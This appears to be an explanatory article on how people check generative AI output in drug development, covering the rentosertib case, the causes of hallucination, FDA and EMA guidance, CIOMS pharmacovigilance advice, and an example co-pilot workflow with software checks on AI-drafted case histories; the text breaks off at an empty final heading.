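# Human Checking of Generative AI in Drug Development

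## Drug development, generative AI and the kinds of human check

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that a regulator allows a company to sell. The process can take more than a decade, and most candidates fail. In recent years, companies have started using generative AI, which produces new content such as text, code or molecular structures. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft and summarize documents. Molecule generators propose chemical structures, many of which nobody has made before. Both produce errors, so companies have a qualified person check the output before it is used, and regulators expect them to do so.

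AI is already used in most stages of drug development. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, across animal and laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after approval. The count is a poor measure of generative AI use, because much of that period came before ChatGPT and the agency's definition of AI includes any machine-based prediction.

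### One drug, from target to patient

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs and untreated patients live a median of two to three years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that designs drugs with generative AI, developed the pill. The company's own scientists are the main source on the drug's early history.

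The first task is to choose a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug will act on. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe supplying PandaOmics, the company's target-finding software, with tissue data from patients, maps of biological networks, and text from publications, trials and grant applications. The software returned a ranked list of genes. After filters for protein type, novelty and suitability for a small-molecule drug, an enzyme named TNIK came first. Biologists and project leaders who receive such a list have reason to be careful with it, because they may not discover that a target is wrong until a phase II trial fails years later.

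The team then gave Chemistry42, Insilico's molecule generator, the crystal structure of TNIK. They set it to propose compounds that would sit in the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, form a hydrogen bond at a particular point and fill a cavity behind it. Medicinal chemists usually receive such proposals and choose which to make. Their choice matters because Insilico Medicine (2026) says it synthesizes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per program. A bench chemist may also get an AI-written synthesis plan, the sequence of reactions for making the compound. Ren and colleagues put the time from target discovery to the choice of a preclinical candidate at roughly 18 months. That figure comes from the company, and a 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution with it.

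Ren and colleagues then tested the compound in mouse and rat models of fibrosis. The legal requirements change at about this stage. Animal safety studies that support an application to test a drug in people fall under Good Laboratory Practice, trials under Good Clinical Practice, production under Good Manufacturing Practice and safety monitoring under Good Pharmacovigilance Practice. The industry calls these rules GxP. They differ in detail, but all require trained staff, written procedures and records that show who did what and when. Target identification and early chemistry lie outside GxP, so a chemist may try a dozen generated structures on a hunch. A toxicologist who lets a language model draft a study report is accountable for every number in it.

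In phase I of human trials, healthy volunteers took rentosertib, 78 of them in the main study, to test its safety and how the body handles it. Phase IIa, according to Insilico Medicine, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity (the air a person can blow out after a full breath) rose by a mean of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. The 71 patients were split into four groups, so the gain was measured in about 18 people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium as rare adverse events. In July 2026 the company announced a phase III trial, which should follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. In clinical trials generally, language models now draft protocols, consent forms and study reports, and physicians, statisticians and medical writers receive the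 drafts.

Rentosertib has not reached the later stages. A company that has finished its trials sends the regulator an application that can run to many thousands of pages. Language models draft summaries for it, which medical writers and regulatory staff correct before the agency's reviewers see them. In manufacturing, the quality unit may receive AI drafts of procedures and of reports on batches that went wrong, but few details are public. BioSpace quoted an AstraZeneca executive in September 2026 as saying that AI can "automate manufacturing processes", with little explanation of how. Pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines, follows approval. A language model may extract details of the patient, drug and reaction from an email or a call note and write a short case history. A drug-safety specialist then judges how serious the case is and whether the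 drug may have caused it.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. It rarely gets spelling and grammar wrong because they follow strong patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. A fluent AI statement that is false, or that its source does not support, is usually called a hallucination.

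Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, minus two corrections. These corrections are small when false candidates far outnumber true ones (a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones) and the model's probabilities are roughly sound. If the model sorts no better than chance, the bound approaches 100%. For facts that follow no pattern, sorting fails when the training text contains too little information about them. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays at the end of this stage. Drug research has many such facts, such as the solubility of an abandoned compound, which may appear in only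 one supplementary table.

Later training aims partly to remove such errors, but the way developers test models works against this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores, on average, a tenth of a point more than "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to do well on these tests are partly tuning it to guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing "I don't know".

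Giving the model the document that contains the answer helps, but the model can still make errors, so a summary may misstate what a report says. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question.

Leading models still differ a great deal in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

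It would be easy to read 59% as the share of answers that are wrong, and that would be a mistake. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test behind these figures, has the definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and just under 5% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Working backwards from that score gives about 65% right and 17% wrong, so Claude Opus 5.5 recalled more facts than Gemini 4 Carbon but was wrong more than three times as often. A low rate does not prove knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The firm has removed questions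 that had become too easy, so these are rates on hard questions. They measure recall of facts in fields from law to health, so error rates on drug-development tasks need to be measured separately.

A model can also give different answers to the same request. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software can be set to always pick the most probable piece, but the answers may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts the hundred billion billion, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many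 users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of addition. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally probable words is picked, and all the text after that word may change too.

A reviewer's approval therefore covers only the text they checked, not what the model produces the next time the same prompt is run. Getting the same answer repeatedly does not confirm it either, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

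### Who decides, and when

In a co-pilot arrangement, the AI drafts or proposes and a qualified person decides what to use, as when a medical writer corrects an AI-drafted trial summary. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps by itself, calling tools such as a database search or a toxicity calculator and acting on their results. The two can be combined. A discovery agent might search the literature, generate fifty structures, estimate their toxicity and pass the best five to a chemist, who decides which to use without seeing the forty-five that the agent discarded.

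*International group proposes best practices for AI in pharmacovigilance* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes two terms for the person's role in drug safety work from a draft report by CIOMS, an international council for medical science. With a human in the loop, a person and a machine make a decision together. With a human on the loop, the machine returns a result or decision by itself and a person checks it. Since a person looks at something in both cases, it is more useful to distinguish them by when the person looks.

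A person in the loop acts before the output takes effect. For example, a medicinal chemist approves each generated structure before the laboratory makes it. A person on the loop watches a process that keeps running unless somebody steps in. Software might sort incoming reports of side effects by urgency while a safety specialist watches the queue and re-examines a sample. Automated laboratories suit this second arrangement. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, a later study of rentosertib in aging cells, used robots to run the experiments and a software pipeline to analyze the images. People can plan such a run and study its results, but approving every well on every plate would make little sense.

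A human in command decides whether to use the system, what work to use it for, and when to switch it off. For example, a head of drug safety is in command if they let the sorting software handle reports of mild rashes but bar it from reports of deaths, even if they never open a report themselves. A company can therefore truthfully say that a human is in command of a system even when nobody reads its individual outputs.

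### What "validation" can mean

Scientists, software engineers and regulators all talk about validating AI, and they often mean different activities.

Tool validation means showing in advance, with test data, that an AI tool performs well enough for a stated use. Ren and colleagues did this for their target-finding method with what they call a time machine approach. They trained the models on data from before a certain date, then checked whether the models could predict which targets drug companies later took up. This is a reasonable test of whether the models can predict the industry's choices. It does not measure whether those targets led to working medicines, and many targets the industry has pursued did not.

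Output review is a person's check of one particular output before anyone uses it. The literature on rentosertib contains an example of the kind of error a reviewer has to catch. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* reports the drug's effect as an improvement of 98.4 mL "versus placebo", but that figure is the change within the treated group. The difference from placebo was about 119 mL. The sentence reads well, so a reviewer would notice the error only by checking the figure against the trial result.

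Experimental confirmation means testing a prediction in the world, by making the molecule, dosing the animal or running the trial.

Passing one of these checks does not mean a compound will pass the others, as rentosertib's predecessors show. The team selected among the generated compounds for ease of synthesis, novelty and medicinal-chemistry properties, as a chemist does when reviewing a generator's output. They then made the chosen compounds and measured their effect on TNIK. The first rounds produced a series that bound the enzyme very tightly, at nanomolar concentrations. This confirmed the main prediction about the compounds, but tests of how a body would handle them revealed problems. Liver preparations broke the leading compounds down quickly. The compounds also barely dissolved, and they inhibited liver enzymes that clear many other medicines, which raises the risk of dangerous interactions.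 The team needed another round of design to arrive at rentosertib.

Testing a tool before use estimates how often it makes mistakes, but someone still has to review its output to find them. A tool that is 95% accurate in testing, for example, will still get about one item in twenty wrong.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* sensibly places benchmark tests and prospective experiments in separate tiers. But it also treats rentosertib's progress into trials as support for AI-assisted target finding in general, and one drug is too little evidence for that. Insilico Medicine reports 31 preclinical candidates so far, of which rentosertib is the first to enter phase III. Even for rentosertib, the evidence for the most important prediction, that blocking TNIK helps people with this disease, is a 12-week trial with about 18 patients per group.

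## What regulators require people to check

Most of what regulators have published about AI in drug development is not law. Companies have to obey regulations, and in the United States the government can seize the products of a company that does not. Guidance is a regulator's advice on how to meet the law, and a company may meet the law some other way. Draft guidance is a proposal published for comment. European regulators have proposed keeping generative AI out of critical manufacturing work, but that text is still a draft. The FDA has cited a company over AI-written documents under a manufacturing regulation that does not mention AI.

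### Purolea and the duty to review

The US regulations on drug manufacturing, parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), are binding. They require a manufacturer to have a quality control unit that approves or rejects the factory's procedures, specifications and finished batches. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, FDA applied these rules to documents that AI agents had written.

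In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The owner told investigators that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the instructions staff follow for every batch. The company had not checked that these documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

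The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without showing that its manufacturing process reliably made products that met their specifications. 21 CFR 211.100 requires this step, called process validation. The owner replied that they had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told them.

Reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have helped here. A reviewer can correct a wrong limit that appears in a specification, but has to know the rules already to notice a requirement that the AI left out. The owner could have read and approved every document line by line and still have shipped drugs from an unvalidated process.

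If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, FDA wants an authorized human representative of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The agency bases this on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to good manufacturing practice, and on sections 211.22 and 211.100 of the regulations. It also advises the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which would do more to address missing knowledge than another approval step. The letter sets no standard for how thorough the review of AI output must be.

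AI was not to blame for the state of Purolea's plant. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading-dock door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable, and it did not adequately test ingredients at risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings in several countries. The quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. Purolea has since stopped production.

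A plant like this would probably have received a warning letter even without using AI, so the case is weak evidence of how AI affects a competent quality unit. It does show that the agency reads existing law as requiring the quality unit to approve a draft whatever tool wrote it, though not whether that responsibility makes anyone safer.

### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's main proposal for AI is the draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, published in January 2025. Its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version. It covers AI models that produce information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, the company has to show that the model is credible, meaning that evidence supports trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The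 draft sets out seven steps for doing this.

Step 1 is to write down the question the model will help answer. The agency's example is Drug A, an imaginary medicine that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so its question is which participants are at low risk.

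Step 2 is to define the context of use, which covers what the model will do and what other evidence the company will consider alongside it. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. That prediction is the only basis for deciding which participants go home.

In step 3 the company rates the model risk, which has two parts:

- Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes to the answer, relative to the other evidence.
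- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm would be and how probable it is.

The company rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision separately, then combines the two ratings to get the model risk. For Drug A, the model alone decides which participants go home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

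The second example in the draft is an AI camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release, which lowers the model's influence and makes the overall risk medium.

FDA gives no low-risk example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose participants in a skin cream trial write comments about the cream's smell. Two employees sort the comments by hand, and the company uses a language model only to cross-check their count. The model has little influence because the company relies on the employees' count. A wrong answer would misstate how many people disliked the smell, which is a minor consequence.

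Human checking reduces model influence only when it adds evidence that does not come from the model. The vial measurements do this because they come from outside the camera system. A drug-safety specialist adds such evidence by comparing an AI-written case summary with the original report, but not by reading the summary and finding it plausible. The agency does not state this distinction, but it follows from the definition of model influence. Two companies with the same number of reviewers could therefore have quite different model risk.

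In step 4 the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, and riskier models require more work. The agency may want only minimal information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may want to know how the model works, where its training data came from, who labeled them and how, and how the company tested the model. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, for example by coming from a different clinical trial. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval.

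If the context of use involves a human in the loop, as with co-pilots, FDA wants the company to evaluate how the person and the AI perform together, not only how the model performs alone. A company that defends a mediocre model on the grounds that a specialist checks its output would therefore have to test the specialist too. It might give reviewers outputs with known errors under normal working conditions and count how many they miss.

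The company then carries out the plan (step 5), documents the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use (step 7). If it is not, the company can bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls, change the modeling approach, or revise or drop the planned use. For Drug A, the company might let the model recommend who goes home but have a physician examine each participant first.

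This report may go to the agency or stay in the company's files for inspectors. In pharmacovigilance, companies generally keep such documents and produce them on request. They remain responsible for safety monitoring and reporting, whatever technology they use.

### Where the draft stops

Many co-pilots fall outside the scope of these seven steps. FDA's draft excludes drug discovery, so it would not have applied when Insilico's chemists chose among generated structures for rentosertib, and it does not apply to an AI-written synthesis plan at that stage.

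The draft also excludes AI that a company uses for operational efficiency, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. One of the agency's examples is drafting a regulatory submission. Using a model to improve the wording of a finished summary would normally be outside the scope. If a model counts cases of liver injury in patient records for a table in that summary, however, it is producing data, and the seven steps would presumably apply. Condensing a 300-page study report into two pages is a less clear case. The model produces no new data, but if it omits a serious adverse event, the agency's reviewers may get a wrong impression of the drug. The agency encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

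Tasks that the draft guidance does not cover are still subject to the law. GxP rules, for example, still apply to a study report that an AI drafted, but there is no AI-specific advice on how to check one.

Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed the guidance as pending in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Staff departures may be one reason for the delay. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft guidance names as a contact for questions, told the publication it was unclear who was leading AI work across the agency. The acting commissioner said that AI, which agency staff also use to summarize documents, remained a top priority.

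More guidance may follow. The FDA's drug center planned a document on AI in manufacturing, according to *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* (Eglovitch, 2026). A later agenda lists 85 planned documents across 14 topics, one of which is AI, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

Since November 16, 2026, the FDA (2026) has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order, so anyone looking for these documents may need to search for the new term. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* notes that the change covers all official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The technology is the same, so a document about super intelligence may concern simple software, such as a program that counts tablets.

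### What the joint principles ask of people

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have agreed on ten short principles, released on January 14, 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that they are not formal guidance, and the FDA says developers "can consider" them. The principles apply to AI that generates or analyzes evidence in animal and laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after approval, but discovery is again not listed.

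EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) includes several principles about people. AI should be "human-centric by design", which is explained only as being in line with ethical and human-centric values. Oversight should be proportionate to risk. Experts in the technology and experts in the work it supports should both be involved throughout its life. Companies should tell users and patients in plain language what the AI is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. Reviewers can use this information to decide what to check first, such as the units if a tool often confuses milligrams with micrograms.

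Under the eighth principle, companies should assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. This agrees with the FDA draft's sentence on human-AI teams, so both agencies now support testing people and software together. Neither document specifies an acceptable error rate for people and AI working together or a minimum number of reviewers. None of the ten principles requires a person to check every output.

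### Human oversight in drug safety

CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) gives more detailed advice for pharmacovigilance. It is the final version of the report whose draft supplied the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". Experts from regulators, companies and universities wrote it, but it has no legal force and does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

The chapter on human oversight states that some oversight is always necessary. A company that runs any pharmacovigilance process without a human in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and have safeguards in place. The amount of monitoring should depend on how much harm an undetected mistake could do. The chapter also states that human review does not by itself guarantee accurate output.

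The final report defines a human in the loop as the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle. This requires only that the person be able to intervene, so the definition covers a specialist who can open each case but clicks through the queue without reading.

CIOMS advises having at least one manual step, with a person fully in control of the final output, where a system performs worse than people do, cases are ambiguous, or the risk is unacceptably high. A company introducing a new system might start by having people check a large share of its outputs. It could then check fewer outputs, or check them less deeply, if measures chosen in advance show that the system is working well. After a change to the system, people should focus their checks on whatever the change affects.

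The paper also describes what to do when such a system fails. Suppose that software for sorting side effect reports into serious and non-serious has missed some serious ones. Staff would then review every report the software labeled non-serious until the company understood and fixed the problem. These are the right reports to check because they normally get the least attention, so a case of liver failure among them could be missed. A specialist who handles the serious reports will soon notice a mild rash among them.

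CIOMS names several weaknesses in human reviewers. They may trust the machine too much, or dismiss a correct answer because they did not expect it. They also tend to miss very rare errors, so as a model improves, its reviewers may become worse at finding the errors that remain. One suggested remedy is to plant simulated errors in a training environment so that staff can practice finding them.

The report predicts that AI will reduce the number of drug-safety specialists and perhaps the experience of those who remain. This could weaken oversight, which depends on their expertise. Specialists probably develop much of their judgment by processing thousands of ordinary cases, which is the work companies want to automate. The report recommends training in how the software works and where it fails. That may teach people to use the tool, but it is less clear that it can replace years of casework.

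Unlike the CIOMS report, the EU AI Act is binding law, but how far it applies to this work is unclear. As it stood in 2025, the Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to prohibited. High-risk systems, such as AI-based medical devices and software for recruiting staff, had to meet strict requirements, including human oversight. CIOMS does not place pharmacovigilance tools in a single category and advises companies to assess each system, with legal advice where appropriate. The Act may therefore require human review of some AI-written case summaries but not others. The EU has since amended the Act, so a company would need to check the current text.

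### The proposed ban in European manufacturing

European regulators went further in July 2025, when they published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP). The guide explains how to meet the EU's manufacturing requirements, which also apply to manufacturers elsewhere that export to the EU. An EMA working group of inspectors wrote the six-page draft with an international association of inspectorates, with the FDA and the UK regulator as observers.

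*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article, describes a European draft on the use of AI in good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers machine-learning models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It does not cover generative AI or large language models, and under the draft, companies should not use them in critical GMP applications, which are those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may still use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for confirming that the output is suitable for its purpose.

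A language model set to always pick the most probable word would still fall under this exclusion, because its answers can still vary and the draft also excludes language models by name.

The exclusion has sound reasons behind it. Annex 22 asks for controls that Drapeau considers sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose language model:

- The company must keep its test data separate from the training data. It cannot prove that it has done so if another firm trained the model on a large part of the internet and does not disclose the contents.
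- The system should record which features of the input led to its answer. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
- The system should flag a case as undecided when its confidence is low. A language model can assign high probability to words that are false.
- The company must control changes to the model. If it rents the model over the internet, the supplier may change it without the company noticing.

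A contract could partly solve the problem of model changes, since a supplier can agree to keep a version fixed and to announce changes. It is harder to ensure that test cases were not in the model's training data, although a company could write new ones after training ended.

Industry objected to the exclusion during the consultation, which closed in October 2025. Many commenters did not want the annex to prohibit particular technologies outright, according to a report in *European GMP Regulations* on an April talk by Brendan Cuddy of EMA (Paris, 2026). They asked regulators to consider how critical the task is, how the company intends to use the AI, and what controls and oversight it has.

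They have a point, because the same model can do tasks with very different risks. Drapeau gives the example of deviations, or departures from the normal manufacturing process. Finding and summarizing earlier deviations for an investigator is a different job from deciding what caused a new one. But the draft already accounts for some of this difference, because it excludes generative AI only from critical uses. The real disagreement is about whether any controls could make generative AI acceptable in a critical use.

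It is also unclear whether drafting would count as a critical use. Master production records, like those Purolea's agents wrote, directly affect product quality, so a strict inspector might call writing them a critical use. A manufacturer might answer that the AI only prepares a draft and the quality unit makes the decision. In the United States, the Purolea letter allows AI to prepare such documents if an authorized person reviews and clears them.

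EMA held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explained beforehand that the agency was reassessing its position and wanted expert advice on safeguards, including human oversight. Industry associations, universities and regulators nominated the experts. The first day was broadcast to the public, and the drafting group met in private on the second. The exclusion remains a proposal until the annex is final. According to Drapeau, no final annex had appeared by August 11, and the inspectors' work plan was to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

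Drapeau thinks the outcome will matter less than it seems, because a qualified person will have to make the final decision either way. Two clauses of the draft support this view. Under clause 3.3, if a company has tested a model less because a person makes the decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, people may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

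The article proposes qualifying people for this work the way factories qualify staff who fill sterile vials. The staff run the whole process with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and any microbes that grow in it reveal a failure of the people or the equipment. A reviewer of AI output would have to show that, under realistic time pressure, they can find an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation or an altered fact. The result would apply only to one person using one version of one system for one task, and a certificate from a general AI course would not count.

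This is a better test than asking whether staff understand the risks of AI, but the two clauses do not show that it would be enough for generative AI in critical work. The regulators wrote them for models with fixed behavior, whose weak points a company can look for in advance. A reviewer who has learned to spot invented references may still miss a kind of error the model has not made before. Another difficulty is that Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured how often their own staff get that process wrong.

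## How a co-pilot workflow runs, from request to signature

The rules make a qualified person responsible for certain outputs but leave companies to arrange most of the work around that person. How many errors a reviewer can catch depends on what the earlier steps provide. There is no standard sequence, so the one below combines steps that recur in published drug-safety and drug-discovery systems.

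| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task | A need and a risk assessment | Instructions, permitted inputs, limits on use | The task is too broad to check |
| 2. Retrieve sources | The request | The documents the AI will work from | A document is missing, outdated or irrelevant |
| 3. Draft with links | Instructions and sources | Text whose facts point to source passages | A fact is wrong, or its link does not support it |
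| 4. Run software checks | Draft and sources | A pass or a block | No rule covers this kind of error |
| 5. Flag uncertain items | Draft and the model's probabilities | Highlighted words or cases | The model is confidently wrong |
| 6. Review | Draft, sources and flags | A draft accepted, corrected or rejected | The reviewer misses the error |
| 7. Sign | The reviewed version | A version with a named person responsible | The signer never saw the sources, or the text changes later |
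| 8. Keep the record | Everything above | A history that others can reconstruct | Only the final text survives |

### A wrong drug name enters the draft

Suppose a nurse emails a company that makes hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. The patient, a 68-year-old woman, took hydralazine for ten weeks, developed joint pain and a fever, and went into hospital. She also takes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for itching at night. Hydralazine can cause a lupus-like illness with these symptoms, so this may be a known reaction. The company uses a language model to turn such emails into short case histories. This invented report will serve as the example for all eight steps.

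The company has already limited the model's task to extracting listed facts and writing them up, so the model does not judge whether the drug caused the illness. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, suggests that language models may be better suited to narrow tasks with answers people can verify, such as finding labeling errors, than to fully autonomous reasoning about drug safety. CIOMS describes a trial at a drug company in which GPT-4 was given a template listing the facts to extract, with hints about where to find them. A vaguer request, such as "assess this case", would give the reviewer no particular passage to check the answer against.

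Next, the software collects the nurse's email and any other messages about the patient. If it misses one, nobody can tell from the draft. For example, the nurse might have written again to say that the fever began before the first tablet. A draft based only on the first email would match that email and still mislead. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, describes two related failures. An answer can cite valid records but overstate indirect evidence, and a model working without retrieved records can treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

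The error enters at the third step, when the model writes that the patient fell ill while taking hydroxyzine and lists hydralazine as her other medicine. In the trial that CIOMS describes, the software gave staff a copy of each source document with references and the extracted terms highlighted. Here a link from "hydroxyzine" would lead to the sentence about itching, which supports only the claim that the patient takes hydroxyzine. The reviewer would have to read the rest of the email to see that the model had swapped the two drugs.

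### Checks that block and checks that warn

A hard check applies a rule with a yes-or-no answer and blocks any output that breaks it. A soft check estimates how likely something is to be wrong and warns a person. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues worked with the drug company GSK to test one hard check and two soft ones on the task of turning Japanese reports of side effects into English case histories.

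The team fine-tuned an existing language model on 131,037 past reports in four languages, each paired with a human-written English summary. Drug-safety experts then judged its English versions of 210 Japanese reports, with two experts reviewing each case and a senior colleague settling disagreements. They rated only 35% of the cases clinically accurate, and about 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information. The model was small and is now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but its output still contained plenty of errors for the checks to find. Human translators also had trouble with these reports. Bilingual specialists judged that the existing human translation captured the original meaning in 125 of the 210 cases.

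The hard check looks for drug names in the Japanese report and the English draft, using GSK's drug dictionary to match brand names with generic names. If a drug appears in only one of the texts, the check blocks the case until software or a person resolves the difference. Hakim and colleagues call an invented drug name a "never event", the hospital term for a serious mistake that proper safeguards should always prevent. In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, the check flagged every drug name the model had invented.

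Twenty cases are too few to support the word "never". Even if each had contained one invented name, a check that misses one name in ten would still have had a 12% chance of catching all twenty. The check also cannot recognize a misspelled name, because the misspelling is not in the dictionary. If the model spells a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct mention satisfies the rule and the misspelling gets through.

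The team ran the same comparison on side effects, using MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms. Many terms failed to match even in the human translations, perhaps because people often describe side effects in ordinary words. A rule that blocked every mismatch would therefore stop many correct reports and make reviewers spend time on false alarms.

In the invented report, the draft passes this hard check because it mentions both hydroxyzine and hydralazine, as the email does. The check would have blocked a draft that mentioned only hydroxyzine. A stricter rule could require the suspect drug in the draft to match the one in the original report. That would work if the nurse had filled in a form with a field for the suspect drug, but an email has no such field, so somebody has to read it to identify the drug.

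GSK's database accepts a report only if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and at least one suspected GSK product. If a maker of hydralazine had a similar rule, the swap might lead it to set this case aside as involving another company's product.

The first soft check in the study screens documents before the model processes them. It turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures how far that list is from those of past reports. The team tested the check by mixing in 25 unsuitable texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. It achieved an AUROC of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen unsuitable text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time. The check is useful for sorting documents, but discarding them automatically based on this score would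 be risky.

The second soft check measures how uncertain the model was at each word or part of a word. If the model gives the possible next pieces of text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is their entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the model is split evenly between two candidates, the entropy is 1. If it gives one of them a 99% probability, the entropy is about 0.08. The software highlights the most uncertain tenth of the text, with stronger color for the top 5% and 1%, so a reviewer can start there.

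When Hakim and colleagues averaged the uncertainty scores over each case, the clinically accurate cases scored higher than the inaccurate ones, contrary to what one would expect. They suggest that the model may have been more confident on the cases it was more likely to get wrong, but still think the scores could be a useful, if subtle, signal. On these data, however, a company that sent only the most uncertain cases to a specialist would have sent the more accurate ones. Averaging over a whole case may also hide differences between individual words. The study gave one example of the highlighting but did not measure how often the highlighted words were wrong.

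For the invented report, the model could well assign high confidence to "hydroxyzine" because the word is in the email, so the draft may reach the reviewer without being blocked or given a warning.

### Review, signature and record

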